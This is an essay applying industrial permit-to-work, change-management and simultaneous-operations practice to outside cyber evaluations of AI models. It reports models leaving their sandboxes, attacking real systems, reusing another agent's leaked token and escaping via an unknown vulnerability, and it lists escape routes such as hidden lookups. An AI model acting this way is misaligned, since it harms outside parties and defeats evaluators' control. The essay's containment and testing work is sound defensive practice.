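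As in Bulletin 97, it helps to separate what stays the same from what changes. A standing agreement can cover confidentiality, transcript sharing and each side's general duties. The page below would then cover a single challenge. Its last column gives the rule that applies if the two organisations disagree.

| Line | What both sides agree | Owner | Evidence | Prevailing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
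| 1. Main hazard | The model attacks a real system or person | Evaluator | Hazard list that both test leads have read | Either side can add a hazard |
| 2. Lead party | A named person at the evaluator, with a deputy for nights | Evaluator | Duty rota with phone numbers | The lead decides, but cannot overrule a stop |
| 3. Model | Named version, misuse filters off, safety training kept | Developer | Record of settings; reply to a harmless request that the filters would block | Developer's |
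| **4. Internet (exposes the false belief)** | **None; the sandbox can reach only the model's API** | **Evaluator** | **Log of attempts to reach outside addresses from inside the sandbox, which the developer has seen; one success means failure** | **The stricter rule; without the log, the developer withholds the model** |
| 5. Claims in the prompt | Every claim about the environment is true | Developer | Prompt with the evaluator's initials beside each claim | Evaluator can strike out a claim |
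| 6. Scope | Attack only the listed internal addresses; do not access the internet, create accounts or contact people | Developer | Same wording in the prompt and the monitor's settings | The narrower scope |
| 7. Target names | No match with a real organisation or domain | Evaluator | Search results from the day of the run | The stricter check |
| 8. Solution | The challenge has a solution within scope | Evaluator | Record of a successful trial | Evaluator's |
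| 9. Credentials | API keys stay outside the sandbox and expire after the test | Developer | List of keys with expiry dates | Developer's |
| 10. Stopping and notice | Any contact with an outside address ends the run, and the duty officers phone each other | Evaluator | Trial alarm before the first run | Either side's order to stop stands |
| 11. Validity | This batch only; lapses if anyone changes the model, prompt or network | Evaluator | Signatures of the managers and of the engineers running the test | The earlier end date |

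Line 4 would have exposed the false belief about internet access, whichever account of the Irregular incidents is right. If Irregular knew that its environment was online, its staff could not have written "none" there, and Anthropic would have seen that the entry contradicted its prompt. If neither company knew, both would have agreed on "none", but the attempts to reach outside addresses would have succeeded, showing that the environment was online.

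The evidence for line 4 also has a pass mark, which the test at Macondo lacked. Both checks create conditions in which a leak should show, and either can mislead if the people running it look at only one route. A sandbox may block ordinary web traffic and still let a model out another way, just as the kill line at Macondo showed no sign of a leak while the drill pipe showed pressure. The evaluator therefore has to try every route it can think of, because finding one closed doesn't show that the others are.

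Line 5 is a second chance to catch the same fault. An evaluator's engineer who has to initial the words "You do not have internet access" will probably want to know whether they are true. If the developer has followed Anthropic's new rule, there will be no such claim to initial, and line 4 will be the only check.

The document lists the main hazard first because BP and Transocean left the main hazard out of theirs. Engineers sign it as well as managers because the North Sea audits found that the people affected by these documents had not checked them properly. Even with both precautions, people could still copy last month's page and change the date. The developer could therefore ask for the raw log behind line 4, with its times and addresses, because a log is harder to copy unnoticed than a tick in a box.

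The most likely objection is that this work takes too long, since Irregular usually delivers results within two or three days. But an evaluator can automate the connection attempts, the domain search and the list of keys, and many entries will carry over from one challenge to the next. The evaluator would have to do much of this work anyway to run a sound test. For example, it would need to check that each challenge has a solution, because an unsolvable one produces misleading scores and also makes the model more likely to break the rules.

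The page would help less in a test like UK AISI's, where the evaluator wants the connection open. Line 4 would list the permitted destinations, and the institute would have to explain why a model as capable as Mythos 5 needed each one. That might have led it to revisit a judgement it had made for weaker models, particularly if line 3 came with the developer's latest findings on what the model could do. But once the connection is open, the safety of people outside the test depends on the model obeying line 6 and on someone noticing quickly when it does not.

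## Permits to work and proof of isolation

A bridging document records what two organisations agreed, sometimes weeks before the job, so it can't show whether a pipe is empty or a sandbox is offline on the morning the work starts. Industrial plants confirm this with a permit to work, a time-limited written authorisation for one dangerous task. Nobody may issue the permit until someone has checked the precautions it names. In the Irregular tests, the models found an internet connection. If the tests had needed a permit, someone would have had to check for a connection before they began.

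### The life of a permit

The usual British reference is HSE's *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (2005), known as HSG250. Its advice is general, so the details differ between sites, but most permits go through the same stages. Suppose a pump that moves liquid propane needs a new seal.

A maintenance supervisor requests the permit, naming the pump and describing the job. Someone who knows the plant works out what could hurt the fitters, such as propane left in the pump or a colleague starting the motor, and writes down a precaution against each hazard. Operators then isolate the pump, which means cutting it off from propane and electricity and proving that it is cut off.

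The issuer, usually a member of the plant's operations team, checks these precautions and signs to authorise the work for a fixed period. The person in charge of the fitters (the user) signs to accept the permit and to confirm that the fitters understand the hazards and the limits of the job. Ideally, one copy stays in the control room and another hangs at the pump.

If the fitters can't finish by the end of the shift, they suspend the permit, and the pump stays isolated. When they finish, they hand the pump back by signing that the work is complete. The issuer inspects the pump, signs for it and closes the permit. The operators may remove the isolation and start the motor only after the permit is closed.

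The issuer and the user of a permit are different people because the operator knows what is in the pipes and the fitter knows which joint he is about to open. The fitter also wants to get on with the job, so he shouldn't decide alone whether it is safe to begin. *Permits Around the World*, a 2012 review by the insurance surveyors Barrett and Scott, calls for signatures from both operations and maintenance before the work starts and again when it ends. The signatures show who "owns" a pump at any moment. Operators may not start it while the fitters own it, and fitters may not open it after handing it back.

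Adding signatures to a permit doesn't always help. Many sites also require the safety department to sign, and safety staff at some of these sites told Barrett and Scott that they had become the final check, in place of operators who knew the site better.

### Locks, tags and proof

To isolate the pump's motor, an electrician opens the circuit breaker, padlocks it open and attaches a tag giving the reason. The lock is needed because a tag alone would not stop someone from restoring the power. The electrician then tests the wires with a meter to prove they are dead. A broken meter can also read zero, so a careful electrician tries it on a live wire first, then on the isolated wires, and then on the live wire again.

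Pipes are harder to isolate because a closed valve can leak. One solution, called double block and bleed, is to close two valves in a row and open a small drain between them. If the first valve leaks, the propane comes out of the drain, where someone can notice it, instead of building up against the second valve. A stronger method is to bolt a solid plate, called a blind or spade, into the pipe.

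Barrett and Scott found that practice often fell short of this. In some regions, electricians commonly tagged breakers without locking them. Few sites required locks on valves, although the best did. Some procedures didn't require a plate to withstand the full pressure of the pipe, so they would allow a thin sheet of metal.

People can also lose track of what they have opened. Operators on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 needed a running list of every flange and plug that workers had opened, so that anyone could see where the system was incomplete. Offshore Norge, the Norwegian offshore industry's association, describes such a list.

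### Two permits on Piper Alpha

Occidental's Piper Alpha platform produced oil and gas in the North Sea. It had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a flammable liquid (mostly propane) that separates from natural gas. One pump ran while the other stood by. On 6 July 1988, pump A was out of service for two jobs, each with its own permit. One job, maintenance on the pump itself, had not begun. The other was to test the pump's relief valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high.

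Fitters took the relief valve to the workshop and covered the open pipe with a metal plate. They finished testing the valve that day, but no crane was available to lift it back into place, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018). The maintenance supervisor suspended the permit until morning and returned it to the control room without telling the operators the status of the job. At the change of shift, the outgoing crew mentioned the work on the pump but not the missing valve, and neither the control room's log nor the maintenance log recorded its absence. These details come from the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which condenses the report of the public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen.

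Pump B stopped at about 21:45, and the operators couldn't restart it. They knew that pump A was down for maintenance but that the work hadn't started, so using it seemed reasonable. The permit for the pump didn't refer to the permit for the relief valve. Macleod and Richardson explain in *Piper Alpha* that suspended permits hung in the safety office, sorted by trade and not by location, so an operator who looked there could still have missed the valve permit. It was also hard to see from the pump that the valve was missing, because it belonged one floor up and about 15 metres away.

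The inquiry concluded that the operators most likely brought pump A back into use, and that condensate escaped from the metal cover, which nobody had fully tightened or tested for leaks. As little as 30 kilograms of condensate may have caused the first explosion, at about 22:00. Fire then ruptured the gas pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to other platforms. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers. Most of the physical evidence sank, so the inquiry relied on witnesses and on ruling out less likely causes.

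No lock stopped the operators from bringing pump A back into service. They only had to restore its electricity and reconnect the air supply that worked its valves. A padlock on those valves, with a tag giving the number of the relief-valve permit, would probably have made them ask what that permit was for.

Cullen's inquiry found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that people did not follow it, that they lacked proper training and that nobody monitored it. The inquiry's report described the procedure as "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded". Forms often lacked signatures or gas test results, and operators often signed off jobs without visiting the worksite.

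Occidental's managers had assumed that the permit system worked because nobody reported problems with it, even though they had received warnings. Ten months earlier, a contract rigger had died on the platform in an accident that exposed weaknesses in the permits and the shift handovers. A senior maintenance technician had also raised concerns about permits at a meeting at company headquarters.

### How often permit systems fail

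*Dangerous Maintenance*, a 1987 HSE report, found that 30% of reported incidents in the British chemical industry involved maintenance. A poor or missing permit system played a part in at least 20% of those, or at least 6% of all reported incidents. The figures don't include jobs that went well, so they don't give a failure rate.

For *A Survey of Permit-to-Work Systems and Forms*, Riley and Weyman (1995) studied how permits worked from day to day by visiting 19 companies with fewer than 250 workers each and interviewing 50 fitters, supervisors and managers. Nearly all the permit forms had a space to describe the job, but only 20% had one for identifying its hazards. In 70% of responses, the permit did not deal with other jobs that might interfere, which was the fatal omission on Piper Alpha. A third of the interviewees had received no training in permits.

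Fitters and their bosses also understood the permit differently. When unsure what a permit covered, 53% of fitters would ask their supervisor, but 35% would probably carry on and do what seemed necessary. Few supervisors or managers expected this. The survey is more than 30 years old and was small (35% of the fitters was probably about six people). It also left out large plants, which can afford better systems.

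Larger sites have had some of the same problems more recently. Barrett and Scott reviewed permit systems from about 90 oil and gas sites around the world, including construction sites. Some companies filed suspended permits together with completed ones, so an unfinished job was easy to overlook. On some construction projects, contractors wrote permits in the language of their home country, which the client could not always read. At one plant, maintenance staff handed back a pump with a drain valve still open, which released hydrocarbons where operators were working. The surveyors usually saw only one or two jobs in progress at each site, and the review gives no overall failure rate.

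Six years later, Scott co-wrote the Loss Prevention Bulletin article. It reports that most permit systems generally worked as designed, but that many still had incomplete hand-back signatures and some sites still isolated valves without locking them.

*Maintaining Safe Operations* (2018) reports a different weakness, found in a joint audit of offshore operators by NSOAF, the forum of North Sea safety authorities. Risk assessments often underestimated how bad an accident could be, for example by assuming a serious injury where several people might die. A crew can perfectly follow a permit based on such an assessment and still lack the right precautions.

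Permits are commonly criticized for turning into paperwork, and there is good evidence that they do. Barrett and Scott found sites where the only precaution on every permit was an instruction to "work safely". One company boasted of how many permits it had audited and seemed unconcerned that many were defective. Five of the companies in Riley and Weyman's survey required a permit for every job, including changing a light bulb, which teaches people to see permits as an obstacle.

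These failures mostly involve entries that someone can write without checking the equipment. A padlock, or a meter reading that a second person has watched, is much harder to fake. AI evaluations should therefore use few permits, reserve them for dangerous tests, and base them on measurements wherever possible. None of these studies compares accident rates at sites with good and bad permits, so we can't tell from them how many accidents a better permit prevents.

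### What Anthropic and UK AISI now require

The practices that Anthropic asked its outside cyber evaluators to adopt in August 2026 cover much of what a permit would check before work begins. The sandbox must be offline by default, the keys that give access to the model must stay outside it, and the evaluator must verify this setup before every evaluation. But Anthropic doesn't specify how to verify it or who should see the result. An engineer could see "offline" in a settings file and consider the job done. The practices also don't require the person who checks the network to be different from the person who wants to start the runs.

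Anthropic also wants evaluators to have the model under test look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. The model first analyses the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This is dangerous, so people have to supervise the test closely and run it without an internet connection, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. Anthropic recommends doing this at length before the evaluation, because a model that is run thousands of times has many chances to stumble on a flaw.

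Finally, the evaluator must confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, since a stuck model is more likely to break the rules. UK AISI has added a stricter check that each task is solvable "by the intended route". Some of the institute's faulty prompts in July had ruled out that route, but an engineer who already knew the answer could still have solved the challenge and approved it. The check should therefore use the exact prompt that the model will receive. It should also confirm, shortly before the runs, that the target is switched on and reachable. A script can replay the known solution, so the check doesn't need an expert each time.

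The institute has also stopped allowing internet access by default in its cyber testing, and now requires someone to justify it. When an evaluator of Anthropic's unreleased models needs internet access, the question is whether the evaluator and Anthropic can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

A useful justification would name each destination, explain why a copy inside the sandbox wouldn't be enough, and expire with the test. For example, storing the most common tools inside the range would have met much of UK AISI's need for a connection, although part of the test may be whether a model can find a tool that nobody thought to provide. Each connection the evaluator approves should go on a running list of openings like Offshore Norge's, so that nobody later assumes the sandbox is sealed.

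### Why trial runs cannot prove isolation

If a model attempts the challenge a hundred times and nothing leaves the network, that doesn't prove the sandbox is isolated, because there may be a way out that the model didn't try. Suppose a model strays in one run in 10,000, the upper limit of the rate that Irregular reported, and each run is independent. The chance that the model stays inside in all *n* runs is 0.9999ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one stray is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

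| Trial runs | Chance that at least one reveals the open connection |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 3,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

An evaluator learns very little from a hundred clean runs, because a model that strays in 3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of producing them. If the model strays once in 10,000 runs, 30,000 runs would probably reveal the fault, but only by causing the accident that the check is meant to prevent. On average, the model would stray in three of those runs, and each time it might attack a real company.

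The chance of finding the fault may be lower than the table shows, because models stray more often in some trials than in others. Of the seven runs in which Claude models broke into real systems, four were attempts at the same challenge, so trials of a different challenge could have missed the problem. Irregular also found that models usually strayed after hundreds of turns, so short trials would have ended too early.

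Trial runs reveal more when the behaviour is common. Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs at UK AISI, and at that rate, 13 trials would have had about a 95% chance of showing it at least once. But the institute had opened that connection on purpose, so the trials would have shown how the model behaves, not whether the network was sealed.

The evaluator can test whether the network is sealed by running a short script inside the sandbox that tries to contact outside addresses. If the sandbox has an ordinary internet connection, the first attempt succeeds within seconds, even if a model would rarely have used it.

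The script has to run on the machine that will execute the model's commands, with the permissions those commands will have, because a test from an engineer's laptop measures the wrong network. It also has to try several routes. It should request a web page, contact an outside machine by its numeric address, and look up website names, since a program can hide outgoing data in these lookups. It should test both versions of internet addressing, IPv4 and IPv6, because engineers sometimes block one and forget the other. It should also try to reach the internet through any server that supplies the sandbox with software.

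The script needs testing, just as an electrician's meter does, because a programming error could make it report no connection whether or not there is one. The evaluator should first run it on a machine that is online, where it ought to connect, then in the sandbox, and then on the online machine again.

The developer can run the outside server that the script tries to reach. The server's log should then show requests from the online machine and none from the sandbox. This gives the developer some direct evidence about a network it can't inspect, but it still depends on the evaluator to run the script in the right place.

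### A permit for one batch of runs

The permit below, with invented entries, is for the offline cyber evaluation described in the bridging document. In that evaluation, the evaluator owns the network and leads on safety. The issuer is the evaluator's duty officer, who is responsible for the network, and the user is the engineer who will launch the runs.

| Part | Entry | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
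| Request | 3,000 runs of one capture-the-flag challenge, on a named model with its misuse filters off | User |
| Main hazard | The model attacks a real system or person, through an open connection or a flaw in the sandbox | Issuer and developer's test lead |
| Other permits | Permit 42: a test on the same servers with an approved connection to one software site. Each permit gives the other's number | Users of both permits |
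| Isolation | The sandbox can reach only the model's API. Only the network engineer can change the firewall, and a note on its settings gives this permit's number | Network engineer |
| Proof of isolation | 09:10, script reaches the developer's server from an online machine. 09:14, all 14 routes from the sandbox fail. 09:19, script reaches the server again from the online machine | Network engineer; developer confirms from its own log |
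| Sandbox test | On Monday, this model made 200 supervised attempts to escape, inside a second sandbox. None succeeded | Supervisor of the sandbox test |
| Solution | 09:25, a script finds the flag by the intended route, using only what the final prompt allows | Author of the challenge |
| Authorisation | Valid from Tuesday 10:00 to Wednesday 22:00 | Issuer |
| Acceptance | "I have read the hazards and limits and will launch only this batch" | User |
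| Release of the model | The developer switches on the API keys, which expire with the permit | Developer's duty officer |
| Check before each run | The script repeats the proof of isolation. A run gets access to the model only if every route fails | Automatic; any failure alerts the issuer |
| **Early expiry** | **The permit ends at once if the sandbox contacts any outside address except the model's API; a check fails or gives no result; the target goes down; anyone changes the model, prompt, harness or network; permit 42 changes; or the issuer goes off duty without a handover** | **Anyone can declare it** |
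| Suspension | The keys stop working, the isolation stays in place, and the permit stays on the control screen. Restarting requires a new proof of isolation | Issuer and user |
| Hand-back | All runs have ended and the transcripts are in storage | User |
| Closure | No program is still running, the keys are dead, and the network engineer may release the firewall | Issuer |

The entry about permit 42 is included because of Piper Alpha. An engineer who opens the firewall for the other test could also open it for this one, and each permit would look fine on its own. The control screen should sort permits by network, so that anyone about to change a firewall can see every test behind it.

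The API keys serve as the padlock. On a plant run by one company, the permit's issuer and user at least belong to departments with different priorities, but here both work for the evaluator and face the same deadline. Letting the developer hold the keys means that someone outside the evaluator has to see the proof of isolation before the model can start. When the test runs on the developer's machines, the developer's network engineer carries out the isolation, its duty officer issues the permit, and the evaluator's engineer is the user.

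The permit lasts for 36 hours because a long run can take more than a day. Most plants in Barrett and Scott's review issued permits that lasted between one shift and one week, and normally revalidated them every shift or every day. A new duty officer should likewise repeat the proof before taking over, instead of relying on the previous officer's signature.

### Whether there is time for this

If a person spent five minutes on a permit for each of 3,000 runs, the permits would take 250 hours, and Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours for the whole job. So people should sign once for the batch, and software should repeat the measurable checks before each run. Trying 14 routes takes a minute or so, even if the script has to wait for each attempt to time out, which is a small delay for a run that may last ten hours or more. Many runs can also do these checks at the same time.

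The supervised search for flaws in the sandbox takes much longer, but an evaluator that already has access to the model can do most of it before the evaluation period begins. Otherwise, the developer will have to allow more time, because three days is too short to test the sandbox against a new model and then run the evaluation properly.

Automating a permit brings new risks. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* advises companies that move from paper to electronic permits to assess the risks of the change and to train people in the permit process as well as the software. Barrett and Scott found surprisingly few computerised systems in 2012, so their review offers little evidence on how well these work. One danger is that a script crashes and leaves no result, which carelessly written software may treat as a pass. The permit above treats a missing result as a failure. The evaluator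 should also occasionally open a route on purpose during a harmless run, to check whether the system refuses to start.

People, not software, have to decide whether a test should have an internet connection and what to do when a check fails. If the script finds an open route 40 hours into a 48-hour job, somebody will want to override it. The evidence from plants is mildly encouraging. In Riley and Weyman's survey, 40% of respondents complained of delay, more than complained of anything else, yet there was little sign of managers pressing people to start without a permit. Workers accepted that they might have to wait. An evaluator's staff will accept delays more easily if the developer has said in advance that a late result is better than an unsafe one.

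### A barrier that the model can attack

Propane may leak through a closed valve, but a capable model might also study the barrier and try another way out. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed sandbox by using a vulnerability that nobody had known about. A script that tried the usual routes beforehand would presumably have found them closed, and the permit would have been correct when the issuer signed it.

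So far, misconfigurations like those at Irregular and UK AISI seem to be more common than models breaking out of a properly configured sandbox. Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its standard sandbox. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to harm outside the sandbox. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but it warns that this may stop being true as models get stronger. A passed isolation check therefore applies only to the model that was in the sandbox at the time, and a stronger model needs a new check.

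Supervised escape attempts are the best available answer to this, but they have the same statistical limit as trial runs. The 200 failed attempts in the permit are consistent with a success rate as high as 1.5%, and at that rate 3,000 determined attempts would produce about 45 escapes. Most runs would be safer than this suggests, because a model working on a solvable challenge has little reason to attack its sandbox. But a model stuck on a real task may search harder for a way out than one that was simply asked to try. The exercise is useful mainly because engineers can repair each flaw it finds, since a clean result is weak evidence that no flaws remain.

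Anthropic recommends a second sandbox for the escape tests, but double block and bleed suggests that an evaluator could make better use of it by keeping it in place for the real runs too. Nothing should ever appear between the inner and outer barriers, so any activity there means that the inner one has failed, and the evaluator can end the run while the outer one still holds. The two barriers should use different software, since a single flaw might otherwise open both. The space between them also needs an alarm so that the evaluator notices any activity, just as somebody has to notice a leak from the drain between two valves.

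## Changes, handovers and simultaneous work

A permit can go out of date during a job because someone changes the equipment or another crew starts work nearby. Chemical plants handle changes through management of change, a procedure that requires a new safety review whenever equipment, people or methods change. They handle nearby work by planning for simultaneous operations, which are separate jobs done at the same time that can endanger one another. UK AISI's July test needed both controls because the institute had put stronger models into an old arrangement and was running many agents that could reach the same public websites.

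### What counts as a change

OSHA's process safety rule requires a written procedure for changes to a plant's chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures, and for changes to its facilities that affect the process. Before making a change, the employer must consider the technical reason for it, its effect on safety and health, any changes it requires to operating procedures, how long it will last, and who must authorise it. The employer must also inform and train everyone whose work the change affects, including contractors' employees, before the affected part of the plant starts up.

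OSHA's guidance on the rule defines change broadly to include revised computer programs, altered alarms and new raw materials. Running the plant outside its approved limits for temperature, pressure or flow also needs a review, even if nobody has touched the equipment. Temporary changes need a review too, and have caused a number of catastrophes. OSHA advises setting a time limit on them because they tend to become permanent.

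The exception is a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. If a fitter swaps a worn valve for one that meets the same specification, everything the original safety review relied on is still true, so a new review would find nothing. The exemption also means people don't have to fill in a form for every gasket they replace. But the exemption only works if there is a specification to compare the new part against. A valve that fits the same pipe but is made of weaker steel counts as a change.

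The size of a review can depend on the complexity of the change. For a minor, well-understood change, OSHA suggests that a checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough. A complex change may need a full hazard study and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

### One matrix and one coordinator

*Simultaneous Operations (SIMOPs)*, a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), exists because the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked for one after an accident at the Wacker Polysilicon plant in Tennessee in November 2020. Two contractor crews were working on a high platform when one overtightened some bolts and released hydrogen chloride gas. That crew wore respirators and chemical-protective clothing. The other crew was there to fit insulation and had only standard equipment, which suited its own job but not the work next to it. The gas cut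 the insulation crew off from the only staircase. Three of its members tried to climb down the outside of the structure and fell, and one of them died.

Under the CCPS method, planners compare the plans for each job with the overall schedule to find overlaps, then work out how the jobs could affect one another. The best solution is to reschedule one of them. If the jobs have to overlap, the planners add safeguards and write a permit that covers the jobs together. One coordinator, typically a site or shift supervisor, briefs every crew at the start of each shift and visits them during the work. If one crew stops because conditions no longer match the plan, the coordinator stops all of them.

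Many sites use a matrix to show which jobs can overlap. Working Together for Safety's *Simultaneous Operations* (2021), a recommendation from the Norwegian offshore industry, uses green for routine combinations, yellow for those that need a risk assessment and red for those that are not allowed. The matrix counts oil or gas production as the first activity, so the user looks up a second job and then reads across to see whether a third can join it. The colour depends on the state of each job as well as its type. If a crew is drilling and the well is not in a safe condition, the most hazardous class of hot work (work that could start a fire) is red, but it becomes yellow if the crew secures the well first.

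Working Together for Safety warns that installations differ too much to share one matrix, and tells each company to check or adapt the example matrix. It gives overall responsibility to the installation manager.

### The fire at Canton

On 21 September 2020, two contractors were working in connected towers at Evergreen Packaging's paper mill in Canton, North, Carolina, while the whole mill was shut down. CSB's *Fire During Hot Work at Evergreen Packaging Paper Mill* (2021) describes how one crew changed its method during the night and started a fire that killed two members of the other crew.

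The towers normally hold wood pulp while chemicals bleach it, and a pipe almost nine feet wide joins them at the top. Universal Blastco was repairing the inside of one tower with fibreglass and a flammable resin. Rimcor was replacing the lining of the other, and two of its workers were blasting the walls clean from a hanging platform.

The night was cold, so the resin hardened too slowly and slid down the walls. Blastco's workers added more of a chemical that speeds up hardening and changed the order in which they applied the layers, but neither helped enough. Sometime after 2 a.m., one of them looked for heating bands, which warm a drum of resin outside the tower, but couldn't find them. The crew took an electric heat gun into the tower instead. At about 5:15 the gun fell into a bucket of resin and started a fire. Blastco's workers got out, but smoke and flames spread through the connecting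 pipe and killed the two Rimcor workers.

Each contractor had separately analysed the hazards of its own job and was "only minimally aware" of the work in the other tower. Each had posted an attendant outside its tower, but the attendants did not speak to each other before the fire. Blastco's crew used mobile phones and Rimcor's used radios. Blastco stated in its paperwork for the night that there would be no hot work, and it told neither Evergreen nor Rimcor about the heat gun. Its workers thought hot work meant sparks or open flames. Evergreen gave contractors a similarly narrow list in its induction slides, although its internal policy covered any activity that could start a fire.

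Evergreen, the host, isolated the two towers from the rest of the mill as a single space, but then issued permits as though they were two. It had no programme for simultaneous operations. It held safety meetings with its contractors twice a day, but these could not cover a tool that a crew fetched in the middle of the night.

CSB found that the cause was Blastco's failure to assess the resin's hazards and keep ignition sources away from it. Poor coordination, including Evergreen's failure to ensure it, made the outcome worse. The state regulator cited both contractors for not coordinating their work, and CSB recommended that OSHA make owners responsible for ensuring coordination.

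Doing the two jobs at different times would almost certainly have saved the Rimcor workers, but a shared radio might not have. Blastco's crew left the tower about two minutes after the fire started and warned Rimcor's workers outside, who radioed their colleagues and got no answer. An immediate warning would have gained roughly those two minutes, which may not have been enough to get off a hanging platform. According to *Board Action Report* (Lyon, 2024), the mill closed in June 2023 and the board then dropped its recommendations to Evergreen as no longer applicable, so the mill never tested whether a coordination programme would have worked.

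A matrix alone could have misled the planners at Canton. They would have looked up Blastco's job as work without an ignition source, as it was classed in the paperwork. When the crew picked up the heat gun, it was doing a different job and needed a new review. A matrix of simultaneous jobs therefore depends on management of change to keep its entries correct.

### Changes that should trigger a new check

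The developer or the evaluator may make a change that the other cannot see. For example, a developer could put a new checkpoint (a version of the model saved later in training) behind the same API, and the evaluator might not notice. The table lists changes that should prompt someone to repeat a check, and who is likely to know about each first.

| Change | Who knows first | What to check again |
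|---|---|---|
| Stronger model or new checkpoint | Developer | Sandbox, using supervised escape attempts; any decision to allow internet access |
| Filters switched off, or a helpful-only version substituted | Developer | Isolation and monitoring, which must make up for the missing protection |
| New harness, tool or prompt | Whoever wrote it | Isolation, scope, and whether the challenge still has a solution |
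| New server, firewall rule or source of software | Evaluator | Isolation of every test on that network |
| Much longer runs, or many more of them | Evaluator | Monitoring and staffing |
| Temporary internet connection | Evaluator | Its end date, and proof that it has closed |
| New domain that matches a fictional name | Nobody, until someone searches | Target names, on the day of the run |

The new domain is an awkward case because neither organisation makes the change. Irregular proposes rechecking names before every run. An evaluator could also register the matching domain itself so that nobody else could take it. This would not solve the whole problem, since one model in Irregular's tests went to a real site whose name was similar to the intended one but not identical.

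Some replacements in an evaluation are like for like, such as rebuilding a sandbox from the same file or renewing an API key with the same permissions. An automatic isolation check is enough for these. But no specification exists to show that a new checkpoint is equivalent to the old one. The developer can test the new checkpoint's abilities, but those tests may be the purpose of the evaluation. It is safer to treat every new checkpoint as a change and do a full review only of those that may be more capable.

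UK AISI admits it was slow to revisit its judgement on internet access, even though it already had finer network access controls in all its other evaluations. A procedure that covered only changes to the institute's own equipment might not have prompted a review, because the important change came with the developers' models. OSHA's guidance would cover the equivalent change in a chemical plant, since it counts a new raw material as a change even if the reactor stays the same.

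If reviewers compare each model only with the previous one, every change may look small enough to accept, even if the changes add up to a large one. They should instead compare each model with the last one that received a full decision. It would also help to record the assumptions behind that decision, for example that models would use the internet only to download tools. A single run that broke an assumption would then be enough to reopen the decision.

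UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, again introduces new models and a new range together. It covers two newer OpenAI models and GPT-5.6 Sol, all with their cyber safeguards off. The range imitates a company network with no deliberately planted way in, which makes the test more realistic but means nobody can confirm beforehand that the challenge is solvable by an intended route. An evaluator using such a range needs another way to keep a stuck model from breaking the rules, such as telling it that "no route found" is an acceptable answer.

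### What one run leaves for another

The UK AISI test also showed that agents from different developers can affect one another. According to OpenAI, another lab's agent had left the GitHub token in the open, and GPT-5.6 Sol used it to investigate whether a system inside the range was checking GitHub or another service for updates, which might have given it a way in.

The institute ran its agents in virtual machines isolated from its other systems, but both developers' agents could reach GitHub, which connected them as the pipe connected the towers at Canton. Running two agents in separate sandboxes does little to isolate them from each other if both can write to the same outside site.

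This can spoil the results as well as cause harm. If a model succeeds with a credential that another model obtained, its score no longer measures its own ability. One developer's model could also read what a competitor's unreleased model has written, which both developers presumably want to prevent.

Two runs can interfere with each other even if they never overlap, because accounts, messages and tokens remain online after a run ends. An evaluator should therefore treat a connected run as still active until someone has found and removed what it left outside the sandbox. This requires listing every account the model opened and every file it posted, and cancelling any credentials it obtained.

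People need a similar handover, because a long run can outlast the shift of the duty officer who started it. On Piper Alpha, the outgoing crew did not mention the missing valve. CCPS recommends briefing all crews at the start of every shift and issuing a new permit if anything has changed. In an evaluation, the outgoing officer should tell the incoming officer about any changes since the last isolation check, the connections now open, the suspended runs and the leftovers still online.

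### One evaluator with several developers

Irregular's faulty setup affected several customers at once. Engineers call this kind of shared part a common point of failure, because it can bring down several systems together. It isn't clear from the arithmetic that developers would be better off each using a different evaluator.

Suppose each evaluator independently has a 5% chance of leaving its network open. If four developers each use a different evaluator, the chance that at least one developer is exposed is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, and the chance that all four are exposed is less than one in 100,000. If they share a single evaluator, the chance of any exposure falls to 5%, but all four are then exposed together. Sharing therefore makes failures less frequent but larger, while the average number of exposed developers stays at 0.2.

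The four developers would have gained more from a check that did not depend on Irregular. If each had run its own outside server for the isolation test, as in the permit described earlier, any one of them could have discovered the open connection. The others would also have benefited if Irregular had told them about it.

Someone also has to coordinate the tests, most naturally a member of the evaluator's staff, who can already see every customer's bookings. IMCA's *Simultaneous operations (SimOps)* (2021), guidance from an association of marine contractors, suggests a way to organise this. Each party prepares a dossier on its own work, then the parties review the risks and agree on a shared interface document. If the AI developers are competitors, the coordinator could read all the dossiers and give each developer only the parts that affect its test.

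The coordinator needs to know each test's times, servers, outside connections, target names, safeguards and rough level of capability. A developer needs much less information. The coordinator might tell a developer that "another job on these servers has an approved connection to one software site", without naming the customer or the model. The coordinator could also move a test to Thursday without giving a reason.

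Leaving out names gives limited protection when an evaluator has only about four large customers, because a developer that hears about a sudden rush of tests may guess that a competitor is about to release a model. The developers should therefore agree in their contracts exactly what the coordinator may share. They should also agree on how the coordinator decides whose test goes first, since the evaluator might otherwise favour its biggest customer.

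### A matrix for concurrent evaluations

The draft matrix below covers tests that share servers or a network. "Yes" means the tests can run together under their normal permits, "review" means the coordinator must first approve extra precautions, and "no" means the tests must run at different times or on separate equipment.

| | Offline cyber test | Cyber test with internet access | Supervised escape test | Change to the network |
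|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offline cyber test** | Yes, with separate sandboxes and keys | Review: separate firewalls, and each permit names the other | No | No |
| **Cyber test with internet access** | Review: separate firewalls, and each permit names the other | Review: agents cannot write to any site that both can reach | No | No |
| **Supervised escape test** | No | No | No | No |
| **Change to the network** | No | No | No | Review: one engineer controls both changes |

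The escape test must run alone because a model that escapes could get into another customer's sandbox or find that sandbox's open connection. Any change to the network pauses the tests that use it, and they restart only after a new isolation check.

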